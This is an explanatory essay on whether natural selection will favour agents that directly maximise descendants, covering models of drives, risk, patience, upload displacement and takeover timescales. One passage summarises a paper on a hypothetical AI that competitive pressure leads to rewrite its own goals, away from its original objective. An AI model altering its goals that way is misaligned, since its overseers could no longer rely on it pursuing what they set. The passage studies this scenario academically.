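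Rayo and Robson (2012), in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, explain why inborn values should include food and not just offspring. They show that valuing offspring alone would be ideal for a fully informed individual, but real people lack some of the information. For example, a woman isn't born knowing that her children will be healthier if their father's immune system is compatible with hers, but men with compatible immune systems seem to smell better to her. In the model, the best utility function for someone who lacks information rewards particular acts as well as offspring. A person with this utility function will sometimes choose extra food over what she believes would bring her more offspring, and on average this is the better choice.

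Samuelson and Swinkels work out how strong the added rewards should be. Suppose someone can eat a meal or refuse it. She reproduces with probability *p* if she eats and *q* if she refuses, and she estimates the difference, *p* − *q*, as *d*. She values reproducing at 1 and gets an extra pleasure, *y*, from eating, so she eats whenever *d* + *y* is greater than zero. She is undecided when *d* = −*y*, and selection favours the *y* that makes the true difference average zero in those cases. If her estimates are right on average when she estimates no difference, the best *y* is zero, and pleasure in food would only distort her choices. If she tends to undervalue food when she estimates no difference, *y* should be positive.

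The strength of a drive therefore depends on the mistakes it has to correct as well as on how important the act is. Samuelson and Swinkels suggest that this is why people cannot hold off blinking for more than a few seconds. Blinking is partly voluntary, but people hardly ever have reliable evidence that they should stop.

An example shows how the result depends on information. Each of 1,000 foragers finds a carcass. Four-fifths of the carcasses are safe, and the rest are rotten. A forager who refuses the meat has a 50% chance of raising a child. Eating safe meat raises the chance to 70%, and eating rotten meat lowers it to 10%.

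| How the foragers decide | Number who raise a child |
|---|---|
| A drive for food: they always eat | 580 |
| A direct aim at offspring: they eat if the meat looks safe, and are right 60% of the time | 564 |
| A direct aim at offspring: they eat if the meat looks safe, and are right 90% of the time | 636 |

Foragers who aim at offspring do worse than those who just eat when their information is poor, because they turn down so much safe meat. The two methods are equally good when the foragers who aim at offspring judge meat correctly two-thirds of the time. At 90%, aiming at offspring is much better.

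The foragers in the second row have the right goal but make a reasoning mistake by trusting a weak sign too much. If they also knew that four-fifths of carcasses are safe, they would realise that even rotten-looking meat is safe 73% of the time. They would then eat everything and do exactly as well as the foragers with the drive. Samuelson and Swinkels's result likewise depends on assuming that people interpret all kinds of evidence by the same rough rule, whether or not the evidence is reliable. Without that assumption, selection would only have to make people value reproduction and reason correctly. The assumption is fair for animals, and still fair for most people most of the time, but people can learn to reason better by using statistics.

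Their model also offers a reason for temptation, such as why people who can leave nuts in the cupboard find it hard to ignore the same nuts in a bowl on the table. Samuelson and Swinkels argue that a forager could judge fairly reliably whether today's hunt was too dangerous, but not whether food would stay plentiful, since famine might come the next year. She would therefore have left more descendants if her judgement decided whether to go hunting, but meat in front of her was very hard to refuse. A direct maximiser with a secure food supply would want to get rid of this reaction.

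Other features of human desire are harder to explain as a liking for useful things. People get used to a higher income and stop enjoying it, and they mind earning less than their colleagues. According to Rayo and Becker's 2005 draft, both tendencies appear in young children and in every known culture. In the published version, *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness*, Rayo and Becker (2007) treat happiness as an instrument for ranking possible actions. They find that it works best when it measures success against a benchmark that moves with a person's own past results and those of her peers. A forager who brings home three kilos of roots can't tell from the weight alone whether she chose a good spot. If she usually brings home two, she probably did, but if everyone else came back with six, she should try elsewhere tomorrow. Because the benchmark moves, happiness keeps drifting back towards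 its average.

Relative rewards of this kind can keep people working hard at something that no longer leads to descendants. A lawyer may compare her salary with her partners' for thirty years and never feel that she has enough. A direct maximiser could make the same comparisons, but would stop once she saw that the extra money was not helping her family grow.

### Does a changing world favour one goal?

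The economist Robin Hanson thinks that varied and changing environments favour direct maximisers. In *On Evolved Values*, he observes that people can think very abstractly about many subjects, yet their values are still "a big mess of opaque habits and desires". Fitness, which selection has favoured in us, can be described much more simply. Hanson argues that a creature that represented its values in this simple form would be better at working out what to do in such environments. This is one of his reasons for predicting that our descendants will come to value descendants directly.

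Cosmides and Tooby would expect the opposite, since they hold that a general system is usually worse at any particular task than one specialised for it. They dismiss the reply that a general problem-solver would cope better with rare or unprecedented situations, arguing that selection shaped the mind through the situations our ancestors met. That is a good explanation of why humans have many drives, but a weaker answer to Hanson, who is talking about a future in which unprecedented situations may be common.

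Whether Hanson is right depends on what changes. If the fruit moves to another valley, hungry animals will look for it there, and a direct maximiser has little advantage over them. Drives fail when the connection between what they reward and reproduction changes, as it did with cheap sugar and contraception. A direct maximiser can then adjust without waiting for selection, but only once she has found out that the connection has changed. That can be slow, because it takes about fifty years to count somebody's grandchildren. If conditions change completely every ten years, her evidence will be out of date. His claim is most convincing for changes that are too fast for selection to follow but slow enough for people to study.

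Simulations could test whether agents with many fixed drives outcompete agents that reason from a single goal. *Between Pleasure and Contentment*, by Gao and Edelman, reports six experiments of a similar kind, in which simulated agents with different happiness-related traits competed in four types of environment. A new simulation could vary how fast the environment changes and how much the agents can learn about it. The result would depend heavily on the penalty the programmers set for calculation, so it would show which conditions favour each design but not which conditions people will face.

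Human history counts slightly against Hanson, because people spread from the tropics to the Arctic with roughly the same set of drives. But none of them had a concept of fitness, so they faced no competition from direct maximisers. Researchers could run a fairer test by combining population registers with a survey of why people wanted children. They could then compare the number of grandchildren of people who plan for the most descendants with that of people who simply love babies, matching the two groups for income and health. If Hanson is right, the planners should have more grandchildren, and their lead should be greatest among people whose circumstances have changed most, such as migrants from villages to cities.

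## What is the argument that direct maximisers would take over?

Suppose that people who plan for the most descendants do have more grandchildren than people who simply love babies. The planners would not necessarily take over, because their children might not share the goal, or the advantage might last only a generation or two. The argument for displacement needs five premises:

1. Agents differ in how directly they pursue their long-run reproductive success.
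2. Offspring tend to resemble their parents in this respect.
3. Agents who pursue success more directly outgrow those who pursue it less directly.
4. The types compete for the same limited resources.
5. Selection continues for long enough.

If all five are true, direct maximisers will make up an ever larger share of the population, and everyone else will dwindle or die out. Bostrom, Hanson and the economist James Miller have each given a version of the argument, though none sets it out in numbered steps.

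### What if one of the premises is false?

Direct maximisers can spread only if some people come closer to being one than others. Bostrom thinks we can safely assume that they do. He expects that some people alive today, if they became uploads (working copies of human minds run on computers), would make many copies of themselves and happily give up leisure to increase their fitness. This is a guess about circumstances nobody has faced, but the premise requires only differences of degree, which clearly exist already.

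Now suppose that planners have four children each and everyone else has two, but the planners' children are no more likely than anyone else's to become planners. If 1% of each generation takes up planning, planners will stay at 1% however many children they have. But planning could spread without every planner's child taking it up. A commenter on *Thou Art Godshatter* gave the example of the Laestadians, a Lutheran revival movement in which many families have ten children, and thought the future belonged to such groups unless many of the children abandoned or modified the faith. If all ten children in a family survive and those who stay marry within the movement, eight can leave and the other two will replace their parents.

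Direct maximisers may also fail to leave more descendants than other people. In twentieth-century Sweden, a direct maximiser who had two children because she believed that small families leave more descendants would have left fewer than a neighbour who had seven because she liked children. Some methods also work only while few people use them. A type that relied on sperm donation, for example, would stop becoming more common once clinics had all the donors they needed.

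What happens to non-maximisers depends on whether maximisers compete with them for resources. If maximisers live on sunlight that nobody else was using, they can multiply a thousandfold without taking anything from others. Non-maximisers then become a tiny minority, even though their number hasn't fallen. Bostrom therefore distinguishes two senses in which one type can outcompete another. In the usual sense, the losers run out of resources and go extinct. In the other, they survive indefinitely, but their share of population and wealth keeps falling.

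In his argument, the losers are "eudaemonic agents", who keep consciousness and worthwhile activities for their own sake, whether or not these raise their fitness. He doubts that they could protect their property from maximisers forever. Even if they could, he would still consider the outcome a disaster, because maximisers would use up space, sunlight and matter that could have served better purposes. Strict property rights would protect what the eudaemonic agents already owned, but their more efficient rivals would reach unclaimed territory first. How bad this seems depends on one's values. Someone who only wants her own family line to live well might be content with a secure but shrinking share of resources.

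Selection must also continue long enough for the advantage to accumulate. In *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson (2008) considered space colonists, some of whom might strip each new place as fast as they could while others disturbed it as little as possible. He argued that the mix of these strategies would depend on how strongly our descendants coordinated their behaviour. In *On Evolved Values*, he writes that he sees no way out except to stop evolution or slow it to a crawl.

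### Bostrom's disequilibrium

Bostrom calls the present state of human nature an "evolutionary disequilibrium", meaning that selection has not had time to adjust our dispositions to the world we now live in. He argues that if technology and society stayed as they are now, people's preferences would come to fit modern conditions better over many generations, possibly by including a direct preference for reproductive success.

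Bostrom argues against the view that evolution will keep leading somewhere good because it has done so until now, which he calls Panglossian after the optimist in Voltaire's *Candide*. Evolution did produce minds, language and science on Earth. But even if life had died out early on 99.9% of the planets where it began, anyone alive to look back would be on a planet where evolution had gone well. Bostrom thinks we have no strong reason either for or against expecting displacement, and he describes two ways it might happen.

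In the first scenario, the Mindless Outsourcers, engineers learn to separate uploaded minds into modules and connect modules from different minds. An upload hires an arithmetic module to do her accounts, then a language module to put her thoughts into words, and eventually an executive module to run her personal life. Uploads who insist on doing these things themselves enjoy it, like people who knit their own cardigans, but they are less efficient and are gradually outcompeted. The result could be a rich and complicated economy with no conscious beings to benefit from it. Bostrom accepts that modules might work best in bundles of roughly human size, each tailored to the others, in which case something like a human mind could survive, but he sees no compelling reason to be confident of it.

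In the other scenario, All-Work-And-No-Fun, the workers may still be conscious but have lost nearly everything that makes life worth living. Humour, sport, art and friendship come from dispositions that helped our ancestors reproduce, but the fittest agents in the future might work without a break at something dull, such as improving the eighth decimal place of some measure of output.

Bostrom gives three reasons not to count on the need for display to preserve jokes and dancing, as it preserves the peacock's tail, which only a healthy bird can maintain. Many natural displays serve to attract mates, and uploads would not need mates. Having an auditor inspect a mind directly might take far fewer resources than a display; lenders already rely more on bank statements than on an applicant's Rolex. And the displays that did survive might be worthless in themselves, like the potlatch ceremonies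 at which Kwakiutl chiefs destroyed much of their own wealth.

Neither scenario requires anyone to have fitness as a goal. An upload might outsource her mind to save money for her church, and a worker might toil all day because she loves it. Bostrom calls the winners "fitness-maximizers", but the term describes the effect of their behaviour, whatever their motives. The scenarios therefore better support the claim that creatures like us would be displaced than the claim that direct maximisers would displace us.

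### Miller's question about stability

Yudkowsky ended *Thou Art Godshatter*, his essay on why evolution gave us so many desires, by asking whether our descendants should fill the galaxies with maximally efficient replicators. He clearly thought they should not. In a comment on the essay, Miller asked whether descendants with genes or code for maximising fitness wouldn't come to dominate the galaxies anyway. If many life forms can choose their own goals, he wrote, how could there be "any other stable long term equilibrium"?

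He argues that maximisers can spread through a population with other aims, but not the other way round. In a world where everyone lives for art, an artist might decide to live for reproduction instead. If her children follow her, her line will grow faster than the others and spread. But if everyone already lives for reproduction, a person who turns to art will leave fewer descendants, and her line will shrink.

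The freedom to choose goals makes it easier for the first maximiser to appear, because it doesn't require a rare mutation. It also makes inheritance less reliable, because a maximiser's children could choose to pursue art instead of reproduction. Maximisers would have a strong reason to prevent this, and if they failed, some of their descendants would keep choosing goals such as art.

Competition might also change the goals of the agents that survive. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) describes a hypothetical AI that wants only paperclips and meets thousands of equally powerful rivals. Each AI can gain a slight edge by partly replacing its original goal with one that makes others more willing to trust it or less willing to threaten it. Under enough pressure, the survivors end up with almost the same goals,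 and the first AI cares only a little about paperclips. Goals would change faster this way than if the less competitive types had to die out. But the AIs converge on goals that help them survive among their peers, which might not include having as many descendants as possible.

### Hanson's "dream time"

In *This is the Dream Time* (2009), Hanson points out that average wealth has been rising only because the economy has grown faster than the population. This cannot continue for ever. If income doubled just once a century, it would grow by a factor of about 10^3000 in a million years, while our galaxy has only about 10^70 atoms. Most rich populations now have few children, but groups such as the Hutterites grow much faster. Hanson expects such groups to grow faster than the economy until most people live near subsistence, unless strong central controls prevent it.

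Bostrom makes the same argument about uploads, who could cause this change much sooner. Human populations grow slowly partly because a baby takes about fifteen years to reach sexual maturity, whereas a copied upload is an adult immediately. He adds that a freely copying population can grow exponentially, while our resources would grow only as some power of time, even if we colonised space in every direction at the speed of light.

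Hanson calls the present a "dreamtime" because people are rich enough to live long and happily while acting on beliefs and values that reduce their fitness. They buy medicine that doesn't make them healthier and have far fewer children than they could support. Foragers also had many false beliefs, but these rarely did them much harm, and their behaviour mostly suited the world they lived in. Hanson thinks our descendants will live near subsistence again and will find our behaviour astonishing. He is more optimistic than Bostrom about their lives and expects them to be basically happy.

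One reader objected that it was unreasonable to assume everyone would be free to reproduce, since whoever is in charge will restrict reproduction wherever it causes them problems. Hanson's claim is conditional on that assumption, so the objection does not refute his reasoning, but it makes the outcome less certain. Nearly fifteen years later, in *Dreamtime Drift*, he said he had not thought much about how hard and painful a return to adaptive behaviour might be.

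The 2009 essay predicts only how our descendants will behave. People can behave in ways that serve fitness without aiming at it, as foragers mostly did. *On Evolved Values*, from 2021, also predicts what our descendants will want. They will know that they "simply value more descendants". Hanson calls this one of the most disturbing theoretical predictions he knows.

He thinks it will come true in almost any surroundings, biological or artificial, as long as selection is strong enough. If mobs punish people who break their rules, selection will favour people who please mobs. If a world government decides who may reproduce, it will favour people who are good at influencing the government. Hanson says that they will do these things as a means to having descendants. However, the examples do not show this. Someone who sincerely craves the approval of the mob might please it just as well as someone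 who is calculating, and perhaps better. (Hanson later changed his mind in part, in *More On Evolved Values*, because the values that people profess also serve to impress their allies.)

Hanson is more persuasive about what happens to people who decline to compete. Suppose someone gives up having a family to build a useful bridge. Everyone who crosses it is better off, but if the inclination to build bridges is inherited, fewer people in the next generation will have it. Someone else might persuade millions of people to wear purple, but if those who promote purple reproduce less than their rivals, the fashion will fade as their numbers fall. Hanson accepts that people may reasonably not care about winning, provided they also accept that people like them will have less and less influence on the future.

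### Would a stronger wish for children be enough?

Selection could remove the disequilibrium without producing direct maximisers. Bostrom himself mentions that people might instead evolve a strong instinctive aversion to birth control. His *The Future of Humanity* adds a strong desire for big families and perhaps a reluctance to spend many years in education. He thinks culture might produce such results faster than genes. The Hutterites, an Anabaptist sect that sees high fertility as a sign of divine blessing, averaged nine children per woman and grew even though many members left.

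Selection can produce drives of this kind more easily than an abstract goal. A wish for babies alone can lead people to have more than they can provide for, so selection would then favour people who also worried about their children's prospects, and later perhaps people who longed for grandchildren. Each addition would bring behaviour closer to a direct maximiser's without requiring anyone to think about fitness. One commenter on *Thou Art Godshatter* thought instead that reinforcing the wish for children would be enough to produce the abstract goal eventually.

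Direct maximisers would have the smallest advantage in Bostrom's frozen world. If nothing changed for long enough, selection could adjust people's drives until calculation hardly improved on them. Hanson's prediction therefore depends on the world continuing to change. For example, people who had evolved a disgust at condoms and pills might still feel nothing about a new contraceptive implant.

A weaker conclusion is that people who care as little about reproduction as most people do today will become a smaller share of the population than people who care more. This requires only an inherited difference in how many children people have. A stronger conclusion is that the eventual winners will have fitness as their explicit goal. This requires their numbers to grow faster than even those of people who love large families.

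### How long would it take?

The speed of a takeover is easiest to calculate using odds, meaning the number of the faster type divided by the number of everyone else. If the faster type has a selective advantage of *s*, its odds multiply by 1 + *s* in each generation:

odds after *n* generations = starting odds × (1 + *s*)^*n*

LibreTexts' *One-Locus Models of Selection* shows that the faster-growing of two types takes over if both always breed true and their relative growth rates stay the same. If the faster type starts as one in a million, its ratio to the other type has to grow about a millionfold for it to reach half the population. With a 1% advantage per generation, that takes about 1,390 generations, because 1.01 to the power of 1,390 is roughly a million.

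To convert generations to years, we can take a human generation to be 25 years, which is about the median for great apes and humans and is the figure used in *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size*. For uploads, suppose that a generation lasts one day.

| Selective advantage | Generations from one in a million to half | Humans | Minds copied daily |
|---|---|---|---|
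| 1% | 1,390 | 35,000 years | 3.8 years |
| 10% | 145 | 3,600 years | 5 months |
| 100% (odds double) | 20 | 500 years | 20 days |

The size of the advantage matters much more than how rare the type is at first, as the worked problems in *Evolution Chapter 17 Answers* also show. With a 10% advantage, a type that starts at one in a billion needs 217 generations, compared with 145 if it starts at one in a million. Reducing the advantage from 10% to 1% makes the process take almost ten times as long.

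A takeover would also be hard to notice for most of its course. With a 10% advantage, the faster type would still be less than 1% of the population after 96 generations, or 2,400 years. It would then take about another 2,400 years to go from 1% to 99%.

Real populations have changed on both of these timescales. LibreTexts describes an allele, or version of a gene, that lets adults digest milk. It is absent from Central European remains more than 5,000 years old, but now makes up more than 70% of the copies of that gene in many European populations. Viruses change much faster. In one experiment, researchers infected a macaque with a laboratory relative of HIV, which reproduces about once a day, and began drug treatment after twelve weeks. A mutation that made the virus resistant to the drug was undetectable in week 13, but every virus had it by week 20.

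The figures for copied minds hold only if one type outgrows another by the stated proportion every day. If all uploads copied themselves daily, none would gain on the rest. Copies also need computers and electricity, and nobody could double the supply of these every day for long. Once computers ran short, a type could grow only as fast as it could earn or seize more of them, which might give it an advantage of 1% a year instead of 100% a day. At that rate, it would take 1,390 years to reach half the population.

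The human figures are uncertain for a different reason. Nobody knows what advantage a direct maximiser would have, and it is unlikely to stay the same for 3,600 years. It could even reverse if circumstances changed. The arithmetic is most useful for showing that an advantage too small to notice in a lifetime can still decide the outcome.

### Most new variants disappear

All these calculations begin with a type that already has many members. A new trait is much less likely to spread when only one person has it. Suppose that people with the trait have 1.1 surviving children on average, while others have one. By chance, a third of people with that average will have no surviving children, and if the first carrier is one of them, the trait ends with her. If she has one child, the risk of losing the trait is nearly as high in the next generation.

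*Fisher's historic 1922 paper On the dominance ratio* (Charlesworth, 2022) explains how Fisher first worked through this problem and how the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane extended his result. Haldane found that when a new variant's reproductive advantage, *s*, is small, its chance of escaping early extinction is about 2*s*. A variant with an advantage of 10% therefore has roughly an 80% chance of disappearing, even in an enormous population, and one with an advantage of 1% has roughly a 98% chance.

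Haldane's rule fails for large advantages. It would give a variant that doubled its odds each generation a 200% chance of surviving, but the real chance is about 80%. *Establishment and equilibrium levels of deleterious mutations in large populations* reports simulations that introduced one variant into a population of 250,000, repeated 200,000 times for each value of *s*. The results followed the rule closely when *s* was small and departed from it as *s* increased.

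Haldane's figure also assumes that family sizes vary only as much as they would by pure chance. *Haldane's formula in Cannings models* gives a more general formula, in which a variant's chance of surviving is 2*s* divided by the variance in the number of offspring. If a few people have huge families and most have none, the variance might be 5, and a variant with a 10% advantage would have only a 4% chance of surviving. A new strategy that depends on rare, very large successes is therefore likely to die out before its average advantage can take effect.

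Bad luck is a serious obstacle for a single mutant, but not for a type that has already appeared many times. A goal that people can learn from a book can arise in many people separately. If 8,000 people, about one in a million of those alive today, each started a separate line with a 1% advantage, about 160 lines would be expected to last, and the chance that all would fail is negligible.

Luck also affects which solution a population ends up with. Charlesworth notes that populations under the same pressure may adapt through different mutations, as human populations did in response to malaria. Similarly, an aversion to contraception might spread through one population because it happened to survive its first few generations there, while direct maximisers took over another.

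## What exactly would a winner have to maximise?

Someone who wants "as many descendants as possible" must still decide how to treat risk, how to weigh a descendant next century against one today, and whether an adopted child who shares her values counts. If she misjudges risk, bad luck that strikes every member at once may wipe out even a large, well-established lineage. More generally, if she decides these things wrongly, her lineage will shrink relative to those of agents who decide them better, and perhaps to those of some who never think about reproduction.

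### Shared luck and separate luck

Suppose a lineage's way of life triples its numbers in good generations and cuts them to a fifth in bad ones, and the two are equally likely. Its arithmetic mean growth is (3 + 0.2) ÷ 2 = 1.6 per generation, well above a rival's steady 1.1. But a good generation and a bad one together multiply its numbers by 3 × 0.2 = 0.6. The geometric mean, which is the steady rate that would give the same result, is the square root of 0.6, or about 0.77. In the long run good and bad generations come up about equally often, so the lineage shrinks by about 23% per generation and almost surely dies out.

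The average of 1.6 is correct, but very few lineages do that well. Over 20 generations, these lineages grow about 12,000-fold on average, and more than a quarter of that average comes from the one in a million that has 20 good generations in a row. The gambling lineage has about a 13% chance of being ahead of the steady one after 20 generations, and about a 0.6% chance after 100.

All this assumes that members share their luck, as farmers in one valley share a drought. If each household's luck is separate, about half the households triple in any generation while the others shrink, and a large lineage reliably grows by 60%. Robson and Samuelson (2019), in *Evolved Attitudes to Idiosyncratic and Aggregate Risk in Age-Structured Populations*, set out the general rule:

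- separate luck: growth rate = ln(average number of offspring)
- shared luck: growth rate = average of ln(number of offspring)

The logarithm in the second line gives disasters heavy weight. Suppose that each generation, a way of life has a 99% chance of multiplying a lineage tenfold and a 1% chance of killing everyone in it. Its arithmetic mean is 9.9, but the lineage has less than a 1% chance of lasting 500 generations.

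Robson (1996), in *A biological basis for expected and non-expected utility*, worked out what this implies for evolved preferences. In a fixed environment, selection favours whoever maximises expected offspring. In a changeable one, it favours people who mind a risk less when it is theirs alone than when everybody shares it. They may even choose a gamble that looks worse in every respect. Suppose the lineage could swap its shared gamble of 3 or 0.2 for one that pays only 2.9 or 0.1, but with separate luck for each household. Each household would get 0.1 less whether its luck was good or bad, but the lineage would go from shrinking by 23% a generation to growing by 50%.

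Hanson (1997), in *Evolved Preferences*, suggested that people may worry less about car accidents and heart attacks than about war, plague or ecological collapse because their ancestors' lineages could survive scattered deaths but not a common catastrophe. The explanation fits imperfectly, since people also fear plane crashes and spiders, which cause scattered deaths.

A lineage can do better still if its members don't all behave alike. Suppose a third of the members take the shared gamble in each generation and the rest live steadily. The lineage then multiplies by about 1.73 in good generations and 0.8 in bad ones, which gives a geometric mean of 1.18. The table compares the four ways of life for a lineage that starts with 1,000 members and has ten good generations and ten bad ones.

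| Way of life | Members after 20 generations |
|---|---|
| Everyone gambles, with shared luck | 6 |
| Everyone lives steadily | 6,700 |
| A third gamble with shared luck, the rest live steadily | 26,000 |
| Everyone gambles, with separate luck | 12 million |

Heller and Nehama (2021), in *Evolutionary Foundation for Heterogeneity in Risk Aversion*, reach a similar result for populations that choose between shared and separate risks. The fastest-growing population contains a range of attitudes, from people who don't mind shared risk at all to people who strongly avoid it, so no single attitude is best for every member to have. A direct maximiser who worked this out might want some of her children to be more willing to take shared risks than she is.

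A later result seemed to contradict Robson's. In *On the biological foundation of risk preferences*, Robatto and Szentes (2017) used a model in which births and deaths happen continuously and gambles change their rates. They found that shared risk was no worse than separate risk for these gambles, which they treated separately from disasters that cut the population all at once. Robson and Samuelson explain that the two results are compatible because each compares the gamble with a different safe alternative. A gamble between tripling and shrinking to a fifth has a negative average growth *rate*, so the lineage declines whichever way the gamble is described. Robson and Samuelson also find that shared risk is again worse than separate risk once a model allows for childhood. If nobody can have children before a certain age, and everyone's fertility after that age rises and falls together, the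 population grows more slowly than it would at the average fertility.

Luck can also pass from parent to child, which makes a population grow faster. Heller and Robson (2021), in *Evolution, heritable risk, and skewness loving*, consider foragers who copy their parents' techniques. Suppose a new technique has a 10% chance of giving a birth rate of 5% a year and a 90% chance of giving none, and nobody dies. If every child's luck were independent of its parent's, the population would grow at the average rate of 0.5% a year. But if children inherit their parents' result, and each person draws a new one only once a century on average, the successful families multiply until they make up most of the population, which then grows by about 4.1% a year. Heller and Robson think this could be why people who dislike most risks still buy lottery tickets. This effect also means that a direct maximiser should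 be more willing to try a long shot if her children can copy it when it works.

### How patient would a winner be?

An agent with the right attitude to risk might still plan over the wrong period. Hansson and Stuart (1990), in *Malthusian Selection of Preferences*, model a population that grows until its environment can support no more people. The preferences that survive are those with the highest fitness given the available resources. People with these preferences act as if they were adding up wellbeing per head across present and future generations, giving each generation equal weight. They follow what economists call the golden rule, saving at the rate that allows the highest consumption every generation can keep up. A family that saves too little, for example by exhausting its soil, will feed fewer grandchildren, and so will a family that saves too much by going hungry to build barns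 it doesn't need.

In *Natural selection and saving*, Collins also describes Hansson and Stuart's argument that harsh environments favour people who work and save more, and that this leads to sparse populations with a lot of capital per head.

Rogers (1994), in *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection*, finds that selection favours less patience when the model includes sexual reproduction. A mother can use a resource now or save it for her daughter, who will receive it a generation later at the age her mother is today. The daughter will then have the same reproductive prospects as her mother has now, but she carries only half of her mother's genes. The saved resource must therefore at least double to pass on as many of the mother's genes as using it now would. In Taiwan in 1906 a generation took 28.9 years, and doubling in that time requires growth of 2.4% a year. Rogers took this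 to explain why long-run real interest rates are around 2%.

He also calculated how patience should change with age, assuming that a person can pass on a delayed benefit to whichever relative will gain most from it. A 20-year-old woman should value an improvement in survival that arrives when she is 40 about half as much as the same improvement now. Young adults should be the least patient, and preteen children should discount benefits only slowly over short delays.

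Robson and Szentes (2008), in a comment on Rogers, show that his argument doesn't imply a 2% interest rate. A woman who gives birth at 20 would need her savings to double in 20 years, which takes about 3.5% a year, while one who gives birth at 30 would need them to double in 30 years, which takes only 2.3%. No single market rate can match both, so most mothers would either save nothing for this purpose or save as much as they could. Rogers also valued all children of the same age equally, although those who inherit more have better prospects. In Robson and Szentes's example, this mistake leads parents to save too little. They still accept his basic idea that selection shapes patience through people's expected contribution to later generations.

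The factor of two comes from sex and would disappear for anything that copied itself whole. *The Evolutionary Theory of Time Preferences and Intergenerational Transfers* finds that in a single-sex model, leaving waste aside, transfers between generations earn an interest rate equal to the population growth rate. In an earlier message, Hanson (1997), also in *Evolved Preferences*, predicted that as people found ways other than sex to exchange information, the longer time horizon of asexual reproduction would win. He expected a future of "very patient risk-averse asexual Bayesians", meaning agents that update their beliefs by the rules of probability. When asked whether he meant clones or offspring designed by their parents, he said the analysis was the same. He credited the factor of two to Hansson and Stuart, but it is Rogers's result.

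Even an agent that cares equally about all future centuries has reason to reproduce early, unless waiting lets its resources grow faster than the population. If the population grows by 1% a year, a child born 70 years from now will be half as large a share of it as a child born today. *The Evolution of Time Preference with Aggregate Uncertainty* (Robson and Samuelson, 2009) finds that selection favours discounting the future at the population's growth rate plus its death rate when everyone's risks are separate, and at a higher rate when people share the risk of dying.

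The reason is easiest to see in a population that grows by half between droughts and loses a third of its members in each one. Even though its long-run growth is zero, a couple who put off having a child miss some of the growth between droughts. The next drought doesn't make up for this, because it kills the same proportion of early and late families. Collins, in *Impatience and aggregate risk*, points out that our ancestors often faced shared dangers such as drought, crop failure and changes in climate. Some of the human impatience that looks like a defect may therefore have raised their fitness.

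### Copies of what?

Hanson's prediction that our descendants will simply value "more descendants" also does not specify which descendants count. One reader replied that selection on genes favours inclusive fitness rather than just descendants, and that the right measure for future evolution without genes will depend on how reproduction works. An agent that can copy itself exactly has a relatedness of 1 to each copy. By Hamilton's rule, it should sacrifice itself whenever this creates more than one additional copy, whereas a human mother would need more than two additional children.

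It is harder to say what a winner would have to maximise when people inherit values as well as genes. Suppose a believer can either raise three children, each with a 60% chance of keeping the faith, or spend her life converting five strangers.

| What is counted | Three children | Five converts |
|---|---|---|
| Her genes | 1.5 | 0 |
| Believers | 1.8 | 5 |
| Believers who are her children | 1.8 | 0 |

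Selection on genes favours a believer who raises children, while selection on her faith favours one who makes converts, even if every convert also seeks converts and none of them has a family. If genes and faith are passed on as a package, and only within families, converts do not help the package spread. The believer cannot work out whether to count copies of her genes, her faith or the package by examining her own wish to succeed.

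The count also affects patience. Hanson considered a meme (an idea or habit that spreads by imitation) that might lead its present host to consume less so that a future host benefits. A gene has a 50% chance of living on in each child. If the future host has only a 10% chance of holding the same meme, Hanson reasoned, memes should favour more impatient behaviour than genes do. By Rogers's method, a 10% chance would imply a discount of 8% a year instead of 2.4%.

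For direct maximisers to take over, the goal of maximising must spread. Someone who learned this goal and measures success only by her genes might have ten children and never teach it to them. Another person might have two children, teach both the goal and persuade six neighbours to adopt it. The second person leaves fewer genes but more maximisers. If people pass the goal on by teaching, it will spread faster among those who measure success by followers, and "reproductive success" will come to mean something different from having a large family.

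Other readers of Hanson questioned whether winning should mean being numerous. One expected that most future agents would be small and care mainly about copying themselves, but that most territory would belong to agents that care mainly about controlling it. This reader compared the first kind to workers, who become more numerous, and the second to states, which become larger. Another suggested that people might come to live somewhat as ants do, in very long-lasting groups whose members rarely reproduce. Displacement concerns shares of both population and resources, and different types could lead in each. For example, one type could make up 99% of the population but hold only 1% of the land.

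### What markets select for

Economists have studied a similar question about firms and investors since 1950, using money, which is easier to count than descendants. Blume and Easley (2007) review the debate in *Market Competition and Selection*. Milton Friedman argued that firms which fail to act like profit maximisers lose resources and disappear, so economists can assume that the survivors maximise profit. Armen Alchian is often credited with the same view, but he claimed only that a firm has to make a profit, whatever its motive or reasoning. To do so, it needs only to do better than its actual competitors, just as the fastest runner wins a race "even if all the competitors loaf".

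In 1992 Blume and Easley tested the idea in a model of investors. Traders buy contracts that each pay out in one state of the world, such as rain tomorrow, and prices depend on what everyone buys. Each trader follows a rule for how much of her wealth to save and how to divide it among the contracts. If one trader's rule gives her share of total wealth the highest expected growth rate, she eventually owns everything. The winning rule is to save at least as large a fraction of wealth as anyone else and to divide the savings among the contracts in proportion to the true probabilities of the states.

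Suppose the chance of rain is 60% every day, and contracts paying £1 for rain and £1 for sun each cost 50p. A trader who wants the highest expected return puts everything on rain. Her wealth grows by 20% a day on average, but she has a 0.6% chance of lasting ten days, since one sunny day ruins her. A trader who puts 60% on rain and 40% on sun multiplies her wealth by 1.2 on rainy days and 0.8 on sunny ones. Her average gain is 4% a day, but the geometric mean of her daily multipliers is about 1.02, so she grows richer in the long run.

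The second trader does not need to aim for growth. Her rule is also the best one for somebody who has correct beliefs, is patient enough and gets the same satisfaction from every doubling of their consumption. A trader who is just as rational but has a different attitude to risk may follow a slower-growing rule and lose everything to someone whose rule doesn't fit any consistent set of preferences.

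Later work changed the conclusion about risk. Alvaro Sandroni, and then Blume and Easley, studied traders who choose how much to save and can make contracts for every future contingency. If total resources stay within fixed limits and all traders are equally patient, the traders with the most accurate beliefs survive, whatever their attitudes to risk. Each of these conditions matters. Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, explain that a patient trader with false beliefs can drive out a less patient one with true beliefs by saving more. In an economy that keeps growing, attitudes to risk affect survival again. If some contracts are missing, optimists may push asset prices so high that well-informed traders sensibly save less, and their share of wealth shrinks.

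Firms are the clearest case of an agent that fails by aiming at a plausible version of success. Dutta and Radner (1999), in *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, define a profit maximiser as a firm that maximises the expected value of its payouts to investors, with later payouts discounted. They prove that such a firm is almost certain to go bankrupt eventually. Each extra pound of capital earns less than the one before, so above a certain level a pound is worth more to the investors than to the firm. Because the firm pays out everything above that level, its reserves never exceed a fixed limit, and sooner or later a run of losses uses them up. A firm that pays out less than it earns on average can keep building its reserves and has some chance of surviving for ever.

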